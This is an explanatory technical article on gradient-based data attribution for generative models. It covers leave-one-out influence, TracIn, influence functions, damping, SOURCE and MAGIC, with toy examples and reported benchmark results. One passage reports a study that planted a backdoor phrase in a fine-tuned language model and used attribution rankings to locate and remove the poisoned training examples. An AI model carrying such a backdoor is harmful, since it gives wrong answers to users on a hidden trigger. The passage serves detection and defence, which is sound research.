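# Gradient-based data attribution for generative models: scoring training examples and reading a noisy ranking

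## Stating which influence is to be measured

Training data attribution is the study of which training examples are responsible for a given behaviour of a machine-learning model. For a generative model, which produces text or images, the behaviour is usually a single output. That output, or a text or image standing for it, is called the query. An attribution method gives every training example a score for the query, and sorting the scores puts the most influential examples first. People use these rankings to debug models, find mislabelled or poisoned data, choose data for further training and, more speculatively, divide payment among the data's owners. Most methods that scale to large models compute the scores by comparing gradients. Before computing them, someone has to make an important decision about what "influential" means.

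### What training does

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the tokens before it. Its loss on a training sequence z adds up how badly it predicted each token that in fact came next, as Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, write it:

L(z; θ) = −Σₜ log p(zₜ | z₁, …, zₜ₋₁; θ)

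Here θ stands for the parameters, the numbers (often billions of them) that training adjusts to lower the average loss over the training set. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. Training adds random noise of a randomly chosen strength to an image and has the network predict the noise. The loss for that image is the squared difference between the predicted and actual noise, averaged over noise strengths and random draws of the noise. Nobody computes that average in full, so in practice the loss computed for a single image is a random estimate of it.

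The gradient of a loss gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Each training step averages the gradients of a small batch of examples and moves the parameters a short distance in the opposite direction. The gradient of a single example, called the per-example gradient, is therefore "the update that the example would contribute" (*Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, 2026), apart from its sign and the step size. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved during training.

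Two training runs on the same data produce different models because the parameters start from random values, the batches arrive in random order, and many training recipes switch off random parts of the network at each step (dropout). Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Data Attribution*, also cite the limited precision of computer arithmetic as a cause. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, therefore treat the dataset as determining a probability distribution over models, and each training run as one random draw from it.

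### Leave-one-out influence

The most literal meaning of influence is the difference an example makes by being there. Let B(q; θ) be some number that measures the behaviour on query q, larger when there is more of it, such as the log-probability of a text. Let θ(D) be the model that comes out of training on dataset D, and θ(D∖z) the model that comes out when example z is missing. Then

LOO(z, q) = E[B(q; θ(D))] − E[B(q; θ(D∖z))]

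where E is the average over the randomness of training. A positive value means that z supports the behaviour: without it, B falls.

Sign conventions differ between papers. Mlodozeniec and colleagues subtract in the order above. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, subtract the original model from the changed one, so under removal a supporting example gets a negative score. Many papers also take B to be the query's loss, which is smaller when the model does better, so the sign flips again. When comparing scores from two pieces of software, it helps to check their signs by running both on a training example whose effect is obvious, such as a copy of the query.

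Consider a model that is a single number, fitted by least squares to the training values 2, 4 and 9, so that it equals their mean, 5. If B is the model's number itself, removing 9 lowers B to 3, so the influence of 9 is +2. Removing 4 raises B to 5.5 (influence −0.5), and removing 2 raises it to 6.5 (influence −1.5). If the query is instead the value 4 and B is minus the squared error on it, the full model has B = −1. Removing 9 changes the model to 3 but leaves B at −1, so the influence of 9 is zero. The influence of 4 is now +1.25, and that of 2 is +5.25. Changing B has reversed the ranking, even though every influence here is exact.

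Measuring leave-one-out influence takes one refit for each training example. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) scored about five million sentences against language models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. Doing this by leave-one-out would take about five million training runs, not counting repeat runs to average out chance. Grosse and colleagues estimate that computing even one gradient for each sequence in a pretraining corpus costs as much as pretraining itself, which in 2023 meant millions of dollars. So people use leave-one-out influence as a reference on small models and estimate it everywhere else.

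Leave-one-out influence is also not obviously the right target. If fifty documents state the same fact, deleting one leaves forty-nine, so each gets an influence near zero even though the model learned the fact only from those fifty. These near-zero values are correct, so a better estimator would not help. Sindlinger and colleagues list this failure to capture the influence of groups among the reasons researchers have come to doubt leave-one-out as a goal.

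### Three choices that fix the question

Li and colleagues define influence more generally, as the expected change in a behaviour measure B after an intervention P on a training example, where a counterfactual training process T turns that intervention into a new model. The influence of an example has no definite value until B, P and T are all specified.

**Behaviour.** The behaviour of interest is often a yes-or-no matter, such as whether the model gave the wrong answer, and so has no useful gradient. *Concept Influence* (2026) allows any differentiable function of the parameters as a substitute, with the loss on the query as the default. Another option is the correct answer's logit, which is its raw score before the model converts scores to probabilities. A hard margin subtracts the highest competing logit from the correct answer's logit. A soft margin compares the correct answer with all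 competitors together and equals log[p/(1−p)], where p is the probability of the correct answer.

**Intervention.** One can remove an example or change its weight. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) describes a dataset as a list of weights that multiply the examples' losses, so removing an example means setting its weight to 0. An influence function estimates the effect of an infinitely small change in weight. Tiny increases and decreases have equal and opposite effects, but larger ones do not. In the toy case above, deleting the 9 moves the model down by 2, while doubling its weight moves the model up by only 1.

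**Training process.** The changed data can be used for a full retraining, for continued optimisation towards the nearest new optimum, or for a single gradient step from the finished model. The definition of influence must also specify how to treat randomness in training. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that the usual definition concerns the average newly trained model, whereas a user often wants to know about one particular model. They fix the initialisation and the data order so that only changes to the data can affect the result. Mlodozeniec and colleagues instead study how removing data changes the whole distribution over training runs. In their one-dimensional regression example, removing one training point shifts the average prediction most, while removing its neighbour shifts the average only modestly but makes predictions vary far more between retrained models. Which point is most influential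 therefore depends on whether the average or the spread matters.

Common methods correspond to different choices in this scheme. Gradient similarity (the inner product of two gradients) corresponds to the change in query loss when a training example gets extra weight for a single step. Influence functions correspond to the change in query loss when the example gets infinitesimal extra weight and the model is re-optimised locally.

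### Measuring how far two rankings agree

Four measures of agreement recur in the literature.

- Pearson correlation is the covariance of two sets of scores divided by the product of their standard deviations. It is 1 when the scores lie on a rising straight line, and a few extreme scores can dominate it.
- Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, so only order counts. When both sets of scores follow a joint bell curve, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, convert one to the other by Spearman = (6/π) arcsin(Pearson/2). A Pearson value of 0.50 becomes 0.48.
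- Kendall's τ looks at every pair of examples and takes the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. With no ties, the rankings agree on a fraction (1+τ)/2 of pairs. It runs lower than Spearman on the same data: for bell-curve scores with a Pearson value of 0.50, τ is about 0.33.
- Top-k overlap is the fraction of the k highest-scoring examples that two lists share. Two unrelated rankings of n examples share k/n on average, so an overlap means little until one knows n.

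The choice among them depends on how the ranking will be used. Someone who will read only the first twenty examples has little reason to care about the order of the remaining million, but a correlation over the whole list mostly reflects that order.

### Exact influences that disagree

To measure how much the three choices matter separately from estimation error, Li and colleagues fitted a regularised logistic regression to 20,000 images from FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten classes. This model has one optimum, which any training run will reach, and they could compute the outcome of a changed dataset to high precision. For each of 1,000 queries, they ranked 1,000 candidate training images, changing one choice at a time, and repeated this with three random seeds for the data pools. They then ran a smaller check with 500 queries and 500 candidates on CIFAR-10, a set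 of colour photographs. For this they used a small convolutional network, which has many optima.

| Choice changed | Rankings compared | Kendall's τ | Top-5% overlap | Same sign | τ on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | loss / soft margin | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Behaviour | loss / hard margin | 0.747 | 0.934 | 0.820 | 0.944 |
| Behaviour | loss / logit | 0.408 | 0.792 | 0.569 | 0.501 |
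| Intervention | removal / extra weight 0.001 | 0.914 | 0.794 | 0.775 | −0.052 |
| Intervention | removal / extra weight 0.1 | 0.771 | 0.593 | 0.749 | 0.060 |
| Process | one step / five steps | 0.957 | 0.914 | 0.992 | 0.970 |
| Process | one step / inverse Hessian | 0.043 | 0.384 | 0.517 | 0.058 |

For a single trained model, loss and soft margin give identical rankings because one is a strictly decreasing function of the other and the signs here are aligned. The rankings can differ after averaging over several retrained models, since the average of a transformed quantity need not keep the order of the plain averages. Switching from loss to logit changes the ranking. The two rankings agree on about 70% of pairs, and roughly ten of the fifty images in the top 5% are different.

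In the last row, Li and colleagues compare the effect of one actual gradient step with the "inverse Hessian" response, which is the shift of the optimum under an infinitesimal extra weight on a training example. The Hessian describes how the training loss curves in each direction, and its inverse converts an example's gradient into a movement of the optimum. The two rankings agree on 52% of pairs (τ = 0.043), barely better than chance, and the signs match about as often. Agreement is higher at the top of the lists, which share about 19 of 50 images where chance would give two or three. Still, someone who correctly computed both gradient similarity and an influence function on this model would get two largely different lists, and might well conclude that one of the programs had a bug.

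In the intervention rows, if the training loss is the usual average over examples, an extra weight of 0.001 amounts to twenty additional copies of an image and 0.1 to two thousand, so it is unsurprising that the order drifts away from the order for removing one copy. With a weight of 0.00001, τ is 0.980, but the signs match for only 78% of candidates. The order is almost unchanged, but zero falls at a different place in the two lists, which is a reason to trust the line between "supports" and "opposes" less than the order.

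Li and colleagues describe the CIFAR-10 results as following the same pattern. That is fair for behaviour and process but generous for the intervention, where agreement with removal is gone at both weights shown and the signs match in only 5 to 11% of cases, far below chance. This is probably because the network had not reached an optimum, so further optimisation moves it in much the same direction whichever example one removes or reweights. That shared movement would be much larger than the effect of the example, and flipping the sign of one score to match conventions would then make nearly all signs disagree. If so, the row is evidence more about how hard it is to obtain exact references in neural networks than about removal and reweighting.

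### A different question, a bias, or noise

Two rankings may disagree because they correctly measure different kinds of influence, in which case more computation will not make them agree. The other possible reasons are two kinds of error, which need different remedies.

Bias is error that stays the same each time the computation is repeated. Most gradient-based scores have it because they approximate a curved response with a straight line. Li and colleagues measured this bias in the FashionMNIST model by holding all three choices fixed and comparing the straight-line score with the true response. For the loss and the hard margin, agreement fell as the gradient step grew from 0.01 to 1. For the logit, agreement stayed high, because a logit in logistic regression is a linear function of the parameters and the straight line is exact. The influence-function score also got worse as the extra weight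 increased from 0.00001 towards 0.1.

Noise is error that changes from one repetition to the next. Vary and colleagues separate two sources of it. Training noise affects the reference, because two models retrained on the same subset of the data produce different outputs. Attribution noise affects the scores, which depend on the particular trained model they came from and on any random compression or sampling inside the method. Averaging over E independent computations divides the variance of attribution noise by E but leaves the bias unchanged, so averaging many biased scores gives a stable ranking by the wrong quantity.

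Ilyas and Engstrom write the expected squared error of a prediction about a retrained model as a sum:

E[(prediction − output)²] = (prediction − mean output)² + variance of the output

A better method can shrink the first term on the right. The second comes from training, and no method can reduce it without changing which influence is measured, as they do by fixing all the random choices.

Rerunning a method with a new seed reveals only noise. Detecting bias requires a reference computed under the same three choices. As Li and colleagues note, when two estimators of the same quantity disagree, at least one is inaccurate, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which.

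Whether a discrepancy counts as bias depends on which influence the scores are meant to estimate. Influence functions match leave-one-out retraining poorly in neural networks, as Grosse and colleagues acknowledge. They treat the scores as estimates of something more local, the effect of fitting the example a little more while keeping the model close to its present parameters and outputs. Much of the gap that counts as bias against retraining disappears when the scores are compared with this local quantity. Changing the target is legitimate as long as the reader of the ranking knows about it, because a statement such as "without this document the model would not have written that" is about retraining.

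### Choosing the measure for a generated text

For text, the natural default is to measure influence on the log-probability of the whole completion given the prompt, as Grosse and colleagues do, which requires no judgement about which words matter. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) likewise attributes full sentences generated by the model, and contrasts this with the common practice of attributing one human-written word, such as "France" after "Paris is in". But the gradient of a completion is a sum over its tokens, and the answer may be only one token among a hundred. The other ninety-nine carry grammar, tone and format, which have their own sources in the training data.

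Li and colleagues tested what this does to a ranking. They fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-8B on 5,000 science questions, each with an explanation and a multiple-choice answer. In 500 examples they replaced the answer with a wrong one, and in another 500 they replaced the explanation with one from a different question. Then they checked which corrupted examples ranked highest under different measures of the query. They scored each ranking by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 when all the examples being sought come first and, in this test, about 0.10 when the order is random.

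With the logit or the margin of the answer token, the wrong-answer examples scored between 0.64 and 0.94, depending on the method. With the loss over the explanation, they scored 0.11 to 0.13, close to random. For the swapped explanations, gradient similarity scored higher with the explanation loss (0.596) than with the answer margin (0.242). The model and training data were the same each time. An answer and the reasoning before it can come from different training examples, and the choice of measure determines which of the two the ranking is about.

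In a second experiment, Li and colleagues planted a backdoor, a marker phrase that made the model give a wrong answer in certain contexts. The backdoor worked on 80.9% of the relevant prompts. TracIn, a method that adds up gradient products over checkpoints, scored 0.872 at finding the 500 poisoned examples when it measured influence on the answer logit, and 0.481 when it measured influence on the loss over the full response. To test cause and effect, they removed the top tenth of the answer-logit ranking and retrained the model. This cut the backdoor's success rate to 5.3%, compared with 5.0% when they removed the poisoned examples directly. The attribution method also mattered, since gradient similarity scored only 0.221 with the same answer logit.

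Narrowing the query to one token means somebody must pick the token, and many behaviours span more than one. A contrast between two sentences is sometimes better. Sindlinger and colleagues ranked training sentences by their influence on a correct sentence ("The boy hurt himself") minus their influence on an incorrect version ("The boy hurt herself"), which cancels what the two have in common. For facts and for two of their four grammatical phenomena, this gave much the same list as the correct sentence alone. For reflexive pronouns and for words like "anymore" that need a negation, the correct sentence alone was not enough to surface the relevant training data.

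The same dilution happens inside the training documents. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a model invented facts so that they knew which documents were the source of each answer. One such document ranked 582nd of 1,000 under the ordinary loss and first when they switched to the negative log-odds, −log[p/(1−p)]. The gradient of the ordinary loss on a token is (1−p) times the gradient of the negative log-odds, so a token the model predicts with confidence contributes almost nothing to the document's gradient, even if it states the fact. On a one-token query, this factor scales every document's score equally, so the change in rank must come from the documents, where each token has a different p. In the terms of Li and colleagues, the switch therefore changes the intervention (which training loss gets the extra weight) but not the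 measured behaviour. Because the model was trained on the ordinary loss, a document's improved rank means the score is better at finding where a fact is stated, but not necessarily at predicting the effect of retraining without the document. In separate retraining tests on an existing fact-tracing benchmark, the log-odds version improved results for the three methods Yu and colleagues report, by a factor of up to 4.9.

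## Computing a score from gradients

Gradient-based scores start from two vectors, the gradient u of the query's loss and the gradient v of a training example's loss. The simplest scores measure only how closely u and v point in the same direction. More elaborate scores also estimate how the rest of training alters the change that the example made to the model. Here, a positive score means that the example lowers the query's loss, and so supports the query.

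### The effect of one training step

Suppose training takes a single step on example z alone, by plain gradient descent with step size η. The parameters move from θ to θ′ = θ − ηv. If the step is short, the query's loss changes by its slope times the movement:

L(q; θ′) − L(q; θ) ≈ u · (θ′ − θ) = −η u · v

The dot product u · v multiplies the two gradients coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. One gradient step on the training example lowers the query's loss by about η times this number, so ranking examples by dot product ranks them by how much one step on each would lower that loss.

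The derivation assumes a short step and plain gradient descent. The first assumption is usually safe for a single step. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared the predicted and actual change in loss on 100 test images at each update of a small digit classifier, and found a Pearson correlation of 0.978. The second assumption is false for most language models, which are trained with the AdamW optimiser, and the resulting error is large.

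Suppose a model has two parameters and the query gradient is (1, 1). Training example A has gradient (3, 0) and training example B has gradient (0, 1). A scores 1×3 + 1×0 = 3 and B scores 1×0 + 1×1 = 1, so A ranks first.

A scores higher only because its gradient is longer. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both gradients, which gives A and B the same score of 0.71. For a single query, this ranks examples by how much they reduce the query's loss per unit of distance they move the parameters. Dividing by the length of the query's gradient doesn't change that ranking, but it prevents the query with the longest gradient from dominating an average over several queries.

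*Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) notes that the dot product overestimates the influence of a few outlying examples with very large gradients, which is one reason to use the cosine. LESS, a method for selecting instruction-tuning data, uses the cosine to keep the length of an answer from affecting the ranking through the size of its gradient, according to *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*. But a larger gradient does move the model further. In an actual training step, A would help the query three times as much as B, and the cosine ignores that difference. The cosine is better suited to finding examples that push the model in the same direction as the query than to predicting how much difference they made.

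### Adding up the steps

A finished model is the product of many steps, and an example's gradient changes along the way. TracIn, the method Garima and colleagues introduced, adds up the effects. In its ideal form, training processes one example at a time, and the influence of z is the total fall in the query's loss over the steps that used z. Summed over all training examples, these influences equal the fall in the query's loss from the start of training to the end. Replacing each fall with its straight-line estimate gives

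TracIn(z, q) = Σₜ ηₜ u(θₜ) · v(θₜ)

where the sum runs over the steps t that used z. If each step uses a batch of b examples, every example in the batch gets a 1/b share.

Few people store the parameters at every step, so the practical version sums over saved checkpoints, weighting each by the learning rate (the step size) at that time. This assumes that training visits every example exactly once between each pair of neighbouring checkpoints, that the learning rate is constant between them, and that the gradients at the checkpoint resemble those at the actual visit. Training a language model on most of its corpus only once breaks the first assumption, because training then visits most documents between only one pair of checkpoints. Garima and colleagues suggest an interpretation that doesn't need this assumption, in which the score estimates the influence z would have had if training had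 visited it at each checkpoint.

Unlike the step-by-step sum, the checkpoint version gives two identical documents the same score even when they are read at different times. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) argues that this brings it closer to expected influence, since identical documents have the same influence on average over random orderings.

With a single checkpoint, TracIn reduces to the dot product, which is then called GradDot. People usually take the last checkpoint, which may be a poor choice because gradients are small once the loss has flattened. On the digit classifier, one checkpoint from the middle of training agreed with step-by-step TracIn better than the last one did. Different checkpoints also pick out different examples. When Garima and colleagues mislabelled 10% of the CIFAR-10 photographs and looked for them with TracIn, they found more of the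 mislabelled deer and frogs with an early checkpoint and more of the trucks with a later one. The combined score placed over 80% of the mislabelled images in the first fifth of the ranking, while influence functions and another baseline placed under 50% there. But this test measures an example's influence on its own loss, so it shows that TracIn finds outliers, which is easier than finding the sources of some other output.

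TracIn also counts only the immediate effect of each step. An update at step 100 changes the starting point of step 101, and later steps may undo it or build on it. TracIn attributes those later changes to the examples used in those steps. Its scores therefore describe how the loss fell in this run, which can differ a lot from the effect of training without z.

### Reweighting a loss at its minimum

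The influence function estimates how the end point of training would move if one example counted slightly more, without tracking the path training took. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought this idea from robust statistics to neural networks.

Let J(θ) be the average loss over N training examples, and suppose training has found its minimum, where the gradient of J is zero. Add a small extra weight ε on example z, so that the new objective is J(θ) + εL(z; θ). Its minimum lies a short distance d away. The gradient of the new objective must be zero there. To first order, the gradient of J at the new point is Hd, where H is the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of J), and the extra term contributes εv. So

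Hd + εv ≈ 0, which gives d ≈ −εH⁻¹v

The query's loss changes by u · d, or −ε uᵀH⁻¹v. Removing z means taking away its weight of 1/N, so ε = −1/N and the query's loss rises by about (1/N) uᵀH⁻¹v. The factor 1/N is the same for every example, which leaves the score

uᵀH⁻¹v

The only difference from the dot product is H⁻¹, which Koh and Liang describe as measuring the "resistance" of the other training points. One example can move the parameters a long way in directions where the loss is flat, but not where it curves steeply, because there even a small movement greatly increases the loss on the other examples.

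Suppose the curvature in the two-parameter model is diagonal, with entries 10 and 1. A's influence is 3/10 = 0.3 and B's is 1/1 = 1, so B now ranks first. A has the larger gradient, but it lies in a direction that the other data constrain ten times as strongly.

In Koh and Liang's logistic regression distinguishing handwritten 1s from 7s, dropping the curvature term H⁻¹ made every training image with the query's label look helpful and every image with the other label look harmful. This happened because pixel values are never negative, so the dot product of two images can't be negative either, and the labels alone determine the sign of the score. Many images with the query's label were actually harmful, and the full formula scored them that way.

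The derivation needs several things to be true:

- The change in weight is small enough for a straight line to describe its effect.
- The loss has second derivatives.
- Training has reached a minimum.
- The loss curves upwards in every direction there, so that H has an inverse and the minimum is unique.

The first condition is the easiest to meet when the dataset is large. In the earlier toy case, where the model equals the mean of 2, 4 and 9, the formula predicts that removing the 9 lowers the mean by 1.33, but it actually lowers it by 2. With millions of examples, removing one is a far smaller change.

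The conditions about the minimum fail for neural networks. *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes that modern networks have many optima and that training typically stops at parameters that are "neither optimal nor stationary". The Hessian there may have zero eigenvalues, in which case it has no inverse. It may also have negative eigenvalues, which reverse the sign of the contribution to the score from directions where the loss curves downwards.

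The usual repair replaces H with the Gauss–Newton matrix G and adds damping, a positive constant λ on the diagonal. G keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the network's outputs but treats the outputs as linear in the parameters. For the usual losses, G has no negative eigenvalues, so G + λI always has an inverse. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) shows that the repaired formula is exact for a different problem, in which the network is treated as linear around its current parameters. That problem minimises the example's loss, multiplied by a small positive or negative weight, plus penalties for changing the network's outputs on the training data and for moving the parameters. Grosse and colleagues used this local quantity as their target instead of retraining.

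Koh and Liang's own check on a network gives little evidence about training from scratch. They trained a network of 2,616 parameters for 500,000 steps, added damping of 0.01 because the Hessian had negative eigenvalues, and compared predicted and actual changes for the 100 most influential images. The correlation was 0.86. But they retrained for 30,000 steps from the already trained parameters, which keeps the new model near the old one, so the check tests the local quantity.

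### Why inversion amplifies noise, and what damping costs

Dividing by curvature scales the errors in a gradient along with the signal. Suppose a compressed or sampled gradient is off by 0.5 in one coordinate. The influence score changes by 0.05 if that coordinate is the example's steep direction (curvature 10), and by 0.5, half of B's score, if it is the flat direction (curvature 1). Because variance grows with the square of the error, the same gradient error produces a hundred times more variance when curvature is ten times lower.

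Errors in the curvature matrix do similar damage. *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the gradient is known exactly and that errors in the curvature estimate average to zero and favour no direction. It finds that the variance of the inverted vector along a direction is then proportional to one over the squared curvature in that direction.

A large network has directions far flatter than any in this example. We can add a third parameter with curvature 0.001 and a query gradient of 1. Both training examples have a true gradient of 0 in that direction, but a small error changes A's to 0.003. The table shows the true scores at several levels of damping and how much the error adds to A's score.

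| Damping | True score of A | True score of B | Error added to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.91 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.003 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.0003 |

Without damping, an error a thousand times smaller than A's real gradient gives A a score of 3.3 and puts B second. Damping of 0.1 removes nearly all of the error and lowers B's score by only 9%. Damping of 10 suppresses the error even more, but it also puts A first again, with a score of 0.15 to B's 0.09. A moves back ahead of B at a damping of 3.5.

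In a direction with curvature h, damping multiplies the undamped contribution by h/(h + λ). The factor is the same for signal and noise, so the signal-to-noise ratio within each direction stays the same. Damping helps by shifting weight from flat directions to steep ones, and works best when the flattest directions hold mostly noise. It also shrinks any real influence in those flat directions, which by Koh and Liang's account of resistance are where a single example can move the model furthest. As damping grows, the ranking approaches that of the plain dot product, so computing the curvature matrix adds little when damping is heavy.

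Another way to suppress noise is to drop the flat directions. Schioppa and colleagues keep only the directions with the largest curvature. In the two-parameter example, keeping one direction would give A a score of 0.3 and B a score of zero.

Damping also makes H⁻¹v easier to compute. Programs often find H⁻¹v by repeated approximation, which can become slow or unstable when H has tiny or negative eigenvalues, as *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (2025) points out. The damping value that keeps the computation stable may not give the best ranking.

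Copying a damping value from another paper is risky because some implementations sum the training loss and others average it. *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (2024) notes that its damping values apply to the averaged loss, while a widely used package adds damping to the curvature of the summed loss. Equivalent settings differ by a factor of the dataset size. With 50,000 images, damping of 0.01 for the averaged loss corresponds to 500 for the summed loss.

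### Following a change through the rest of training

Differentiating through the training run, or unrolling, avoids the assumption that training reached a minimum. Suppose a little extra weight on z at one step displaces the parameters by d. At the next step the gradient differs by Hd, so the displacement becomes (I − ηH)d. Each later step multiplies the displacement by another factor of this form. The derivative of the final parameters with respect to the weight of z is a sum over the steps that used z. Each term is the displacement per unit of extra weight at that step, multiplied by the factors from all later steps. The dot product of this derivative with the query gradient gives the score.

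Each training step multiplies a displacement along a direction with curvature h by 1 − ηh, where η is the step size. In the running example, with a step size of 0.01, a displacement shrinks by 10% per step along the steep direction and by 1% along the flat one. After a hundred steps, about 37% of the flat displacement remains and almost none of the steep one. TracIn leaves out these factors, so it counts a displacement from early training in full even if later steps have erased it.

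Exact unrolling needs the state of the optimiser at every step. SOURCE, which Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling*, needs only a handful of checkpoints. It cuts the run into segments and treats the average gradient, average curvature and learning rate as constant within each. It also treats the variation at different steps as statistically independent. The long product of factors then collapses into a formula. For a segment of K steps, the example's accumulated push in a direction of curvature h gets multiplied by

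(1 − e^(−ηKh)) / h

where the influence function would have 1/h. To carry the push through a later segment, SOURCE multiplies it by that segment's e^(−ηKh).

For steep directions the formula is close to 1/h, as in the influence function. For flat directions it levels off at ηK, because a short run can't move the parameters far in any direction. Bae and colleagues point out that 1/(h + λ) behaves in much the same way if λ = 1/(ηK), so damping represents the limited length of training.

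In the running example, ten steps of size 0.01 correspond to damping of 10, and SOURCE scores A at 0.19 and B at 0.10. A thousand steps correspond to damping of 0.1, and the scores become 0.30 for A and 1.00 for B. B overtakes A at about the 35th step. Each ranking is correct for a run of that length.

SOURCE can also handle training in stages, such as pretraining followed by fine-tuning, where a single influence function at the final parameters cannot represent data used only in the first stage. Its weakness is the assumption of constant averages, which is inaccurate when gradients change quickly. Using more segments helps but requires more checkpoints and curvature estimates.

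Many trajectory methods use the formula for plain gradient descent even when the model was trained with a different optimizer. AdamW divides each parameter's step by a running measure of the size of its gradients, and it carries over momentum from earlier steps. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) derived an unrolled score for AdamW in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* and compared it with the plain version. They checked both scores against the change in loss they measured after dropping an example from one recorded step and continuing the same run. For GPT-2 trained further on Wikipedia text at a learning rate of 0.00005, the rank correlation with the measured change was 0.43 for the plain score and 0.83 for the AdamW score.

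For Llama 3.2-1B at the lowest learning rate tested, the AdamW version raised it from 0.33 to 0.67. At a learning rate twelve times higher, even the AdamW version reached only 0.28. Deng and colleagues attribute most of the remaining error to the straight-line approximation of how the parameters respond. This error grows with the learning rate and the number of remaining steps.

### An exact derivative for one run

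MAGIC, by Ilyas and Engstrom, computes the unrolled derivative without approximating the curvature or assuming anything about convergence. It treats the training run as a function from the examples' weights to the query's loss, with initialisation and data order fixed, and differentiates that function by the chain rule. The method starts with the query gradient at the final model and works backwards through the training steps. At each step it loads the optimiser's state and the batch, records how the weight of each example in the batch affected the query's loss, and converts the loss's sensitivity to the current state into its sensitivity to the previous state. For Adam-type optimisers the state includes momentum and the running gradient sizes, which avoids optimiser mismatch.

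The obstacle is memory, because storing every intermediate calculation would take terabytes even for a toy digit classifier, according to *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025). The paper's algorithm, REPLAY, saves a few states and recomputes the others by rerunning parts of training, which is possible because the run is deterministic. It divides the run into k segments, each segment into k more, and so on. A run of 1,000 steps with k = 10 needs roughly 30 stored states and four times the steps of ordinary training, plus the differentiation itself.

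An exact derivative can be useless if the function is too jagged. Engstrom and colleagues found that standard training recipes often give infinite values, and that the recipe must first be changed so that the result responds smoothly to the data weights. For Adam, Ilyas and Engstrom put a small constant inside a square root in the update. They also found that it was enough to train for a few hundred steps first and attribute only the later training, which leaves the data from those first steps without scores. In either case, someone who wants to use MAGIC needs to plan for it before training the model.

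Predicting a removal also requires extrapolation. MAGIC knows the slope at full weight and extends the line to weight zero. To see how well this works, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random subsets of the training data, retrained with the same initialisation and order, and compared predicted with actual losses by rank correlation, averaged over queries (the linear datamodeling score, or LDS). They tested:

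- a small image classifier, ResNet-9, trained on 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, with 50 test images as queries
- GPT-2 fine-tuned on 4,608 chunks of Wikipedia text, with 50 held-out samples as queries
- Gemma-2B fine-tuned on about 300,000 instruction examples through a small set of added parameters, with 32 exam questions as queries

With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC scored 0.96 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. On Gemma-2B it scored 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's accuracy fell as the share of data removed rose to 20%, because its linear approximation is less accurate further from the full dataset.

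Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, an open-source attribution library, repeated the GPT-2 experiment with 400 retrained models and 50 queries and found a similar result. MAGIC scored 0.983 and SOURCE 0.387. An influence function using EK-FAC, a compact approximation of the curvature matrix, scored 0.257, and TrackStar, which also compresses the gradients, scored 0.184. Part of the gap arises because the methods are scored against one particular training run. Only MAGIC differentiates through that exact run, while the other methods estimate something closer to an average over runs.

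In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) tested 500 queries per model and repeated the whole procedure for ten seeds of ResNet-9 and four seeds of a 92-million-parameter language model fine-tuned on short stories. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) set a harder task, training language models from scratch on web text and arithmetic.

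| Test of MAGIC | Part of training attributed | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, ResNet-9 | full run, 1% of data removed | 0.91 |
| Chen and colleagues, ResNet-9 | full run, 5% removed | 0.78 |
| Chen and colleagues, language model | fine-tuning, 1% or 5% removed | above 0.99 |
| Lee and colleagues, 86 million parameters | full pretraining, derivative clipped | 0.17–0.22 |
| Lee and colleagues, 152 million parameters | four windows of 100 steps | 0.86–0.99 |

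The method failed on full pretraining because the running derivative grew by 0.4 to 0.5% per step. Over 30,518 steps that compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵⁰, which is too large for single-precision numbers, and 44.7% of the scores were infinite or undefined. Clipping the derivative kept the numbers finite but did not make the predictions good. The LDS for the clipped scores can't be distinguished from zero, though it is a rough estimate because there were only 12 retrained models per seed. Windows of 100 steps worked well. A window of 400 steps on the smaller model scored −0.08, but the batches there were also smaller, so window length may not be the only reason for the low score.

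### What MAGIC costs and what one run can't show

MAGIC needs a separate backward pass through training for each query, which Ilyas and Engstrom put at three to five times the compute of training the model. For one CIFAR-10 image, this took 15 minutes on a single A100 processor, less than the older methods needed. But those methods can reuse most of their work for the next query, while MAGIC has to start again, so a thousand queries would take as much compute as several thousand training runs.

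When the behaviour being studied is an average over many queries, one pass over the training data is enough, because the derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives. Quirke and colleagues used this to trace a 7-billion-parameter model's performance on a biosecurity test to individual tokens in 130 million tokens of fine-tuning data. Removing the most influential 10% of tokens and retraining raised the test loss by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when a random 10% were removed.

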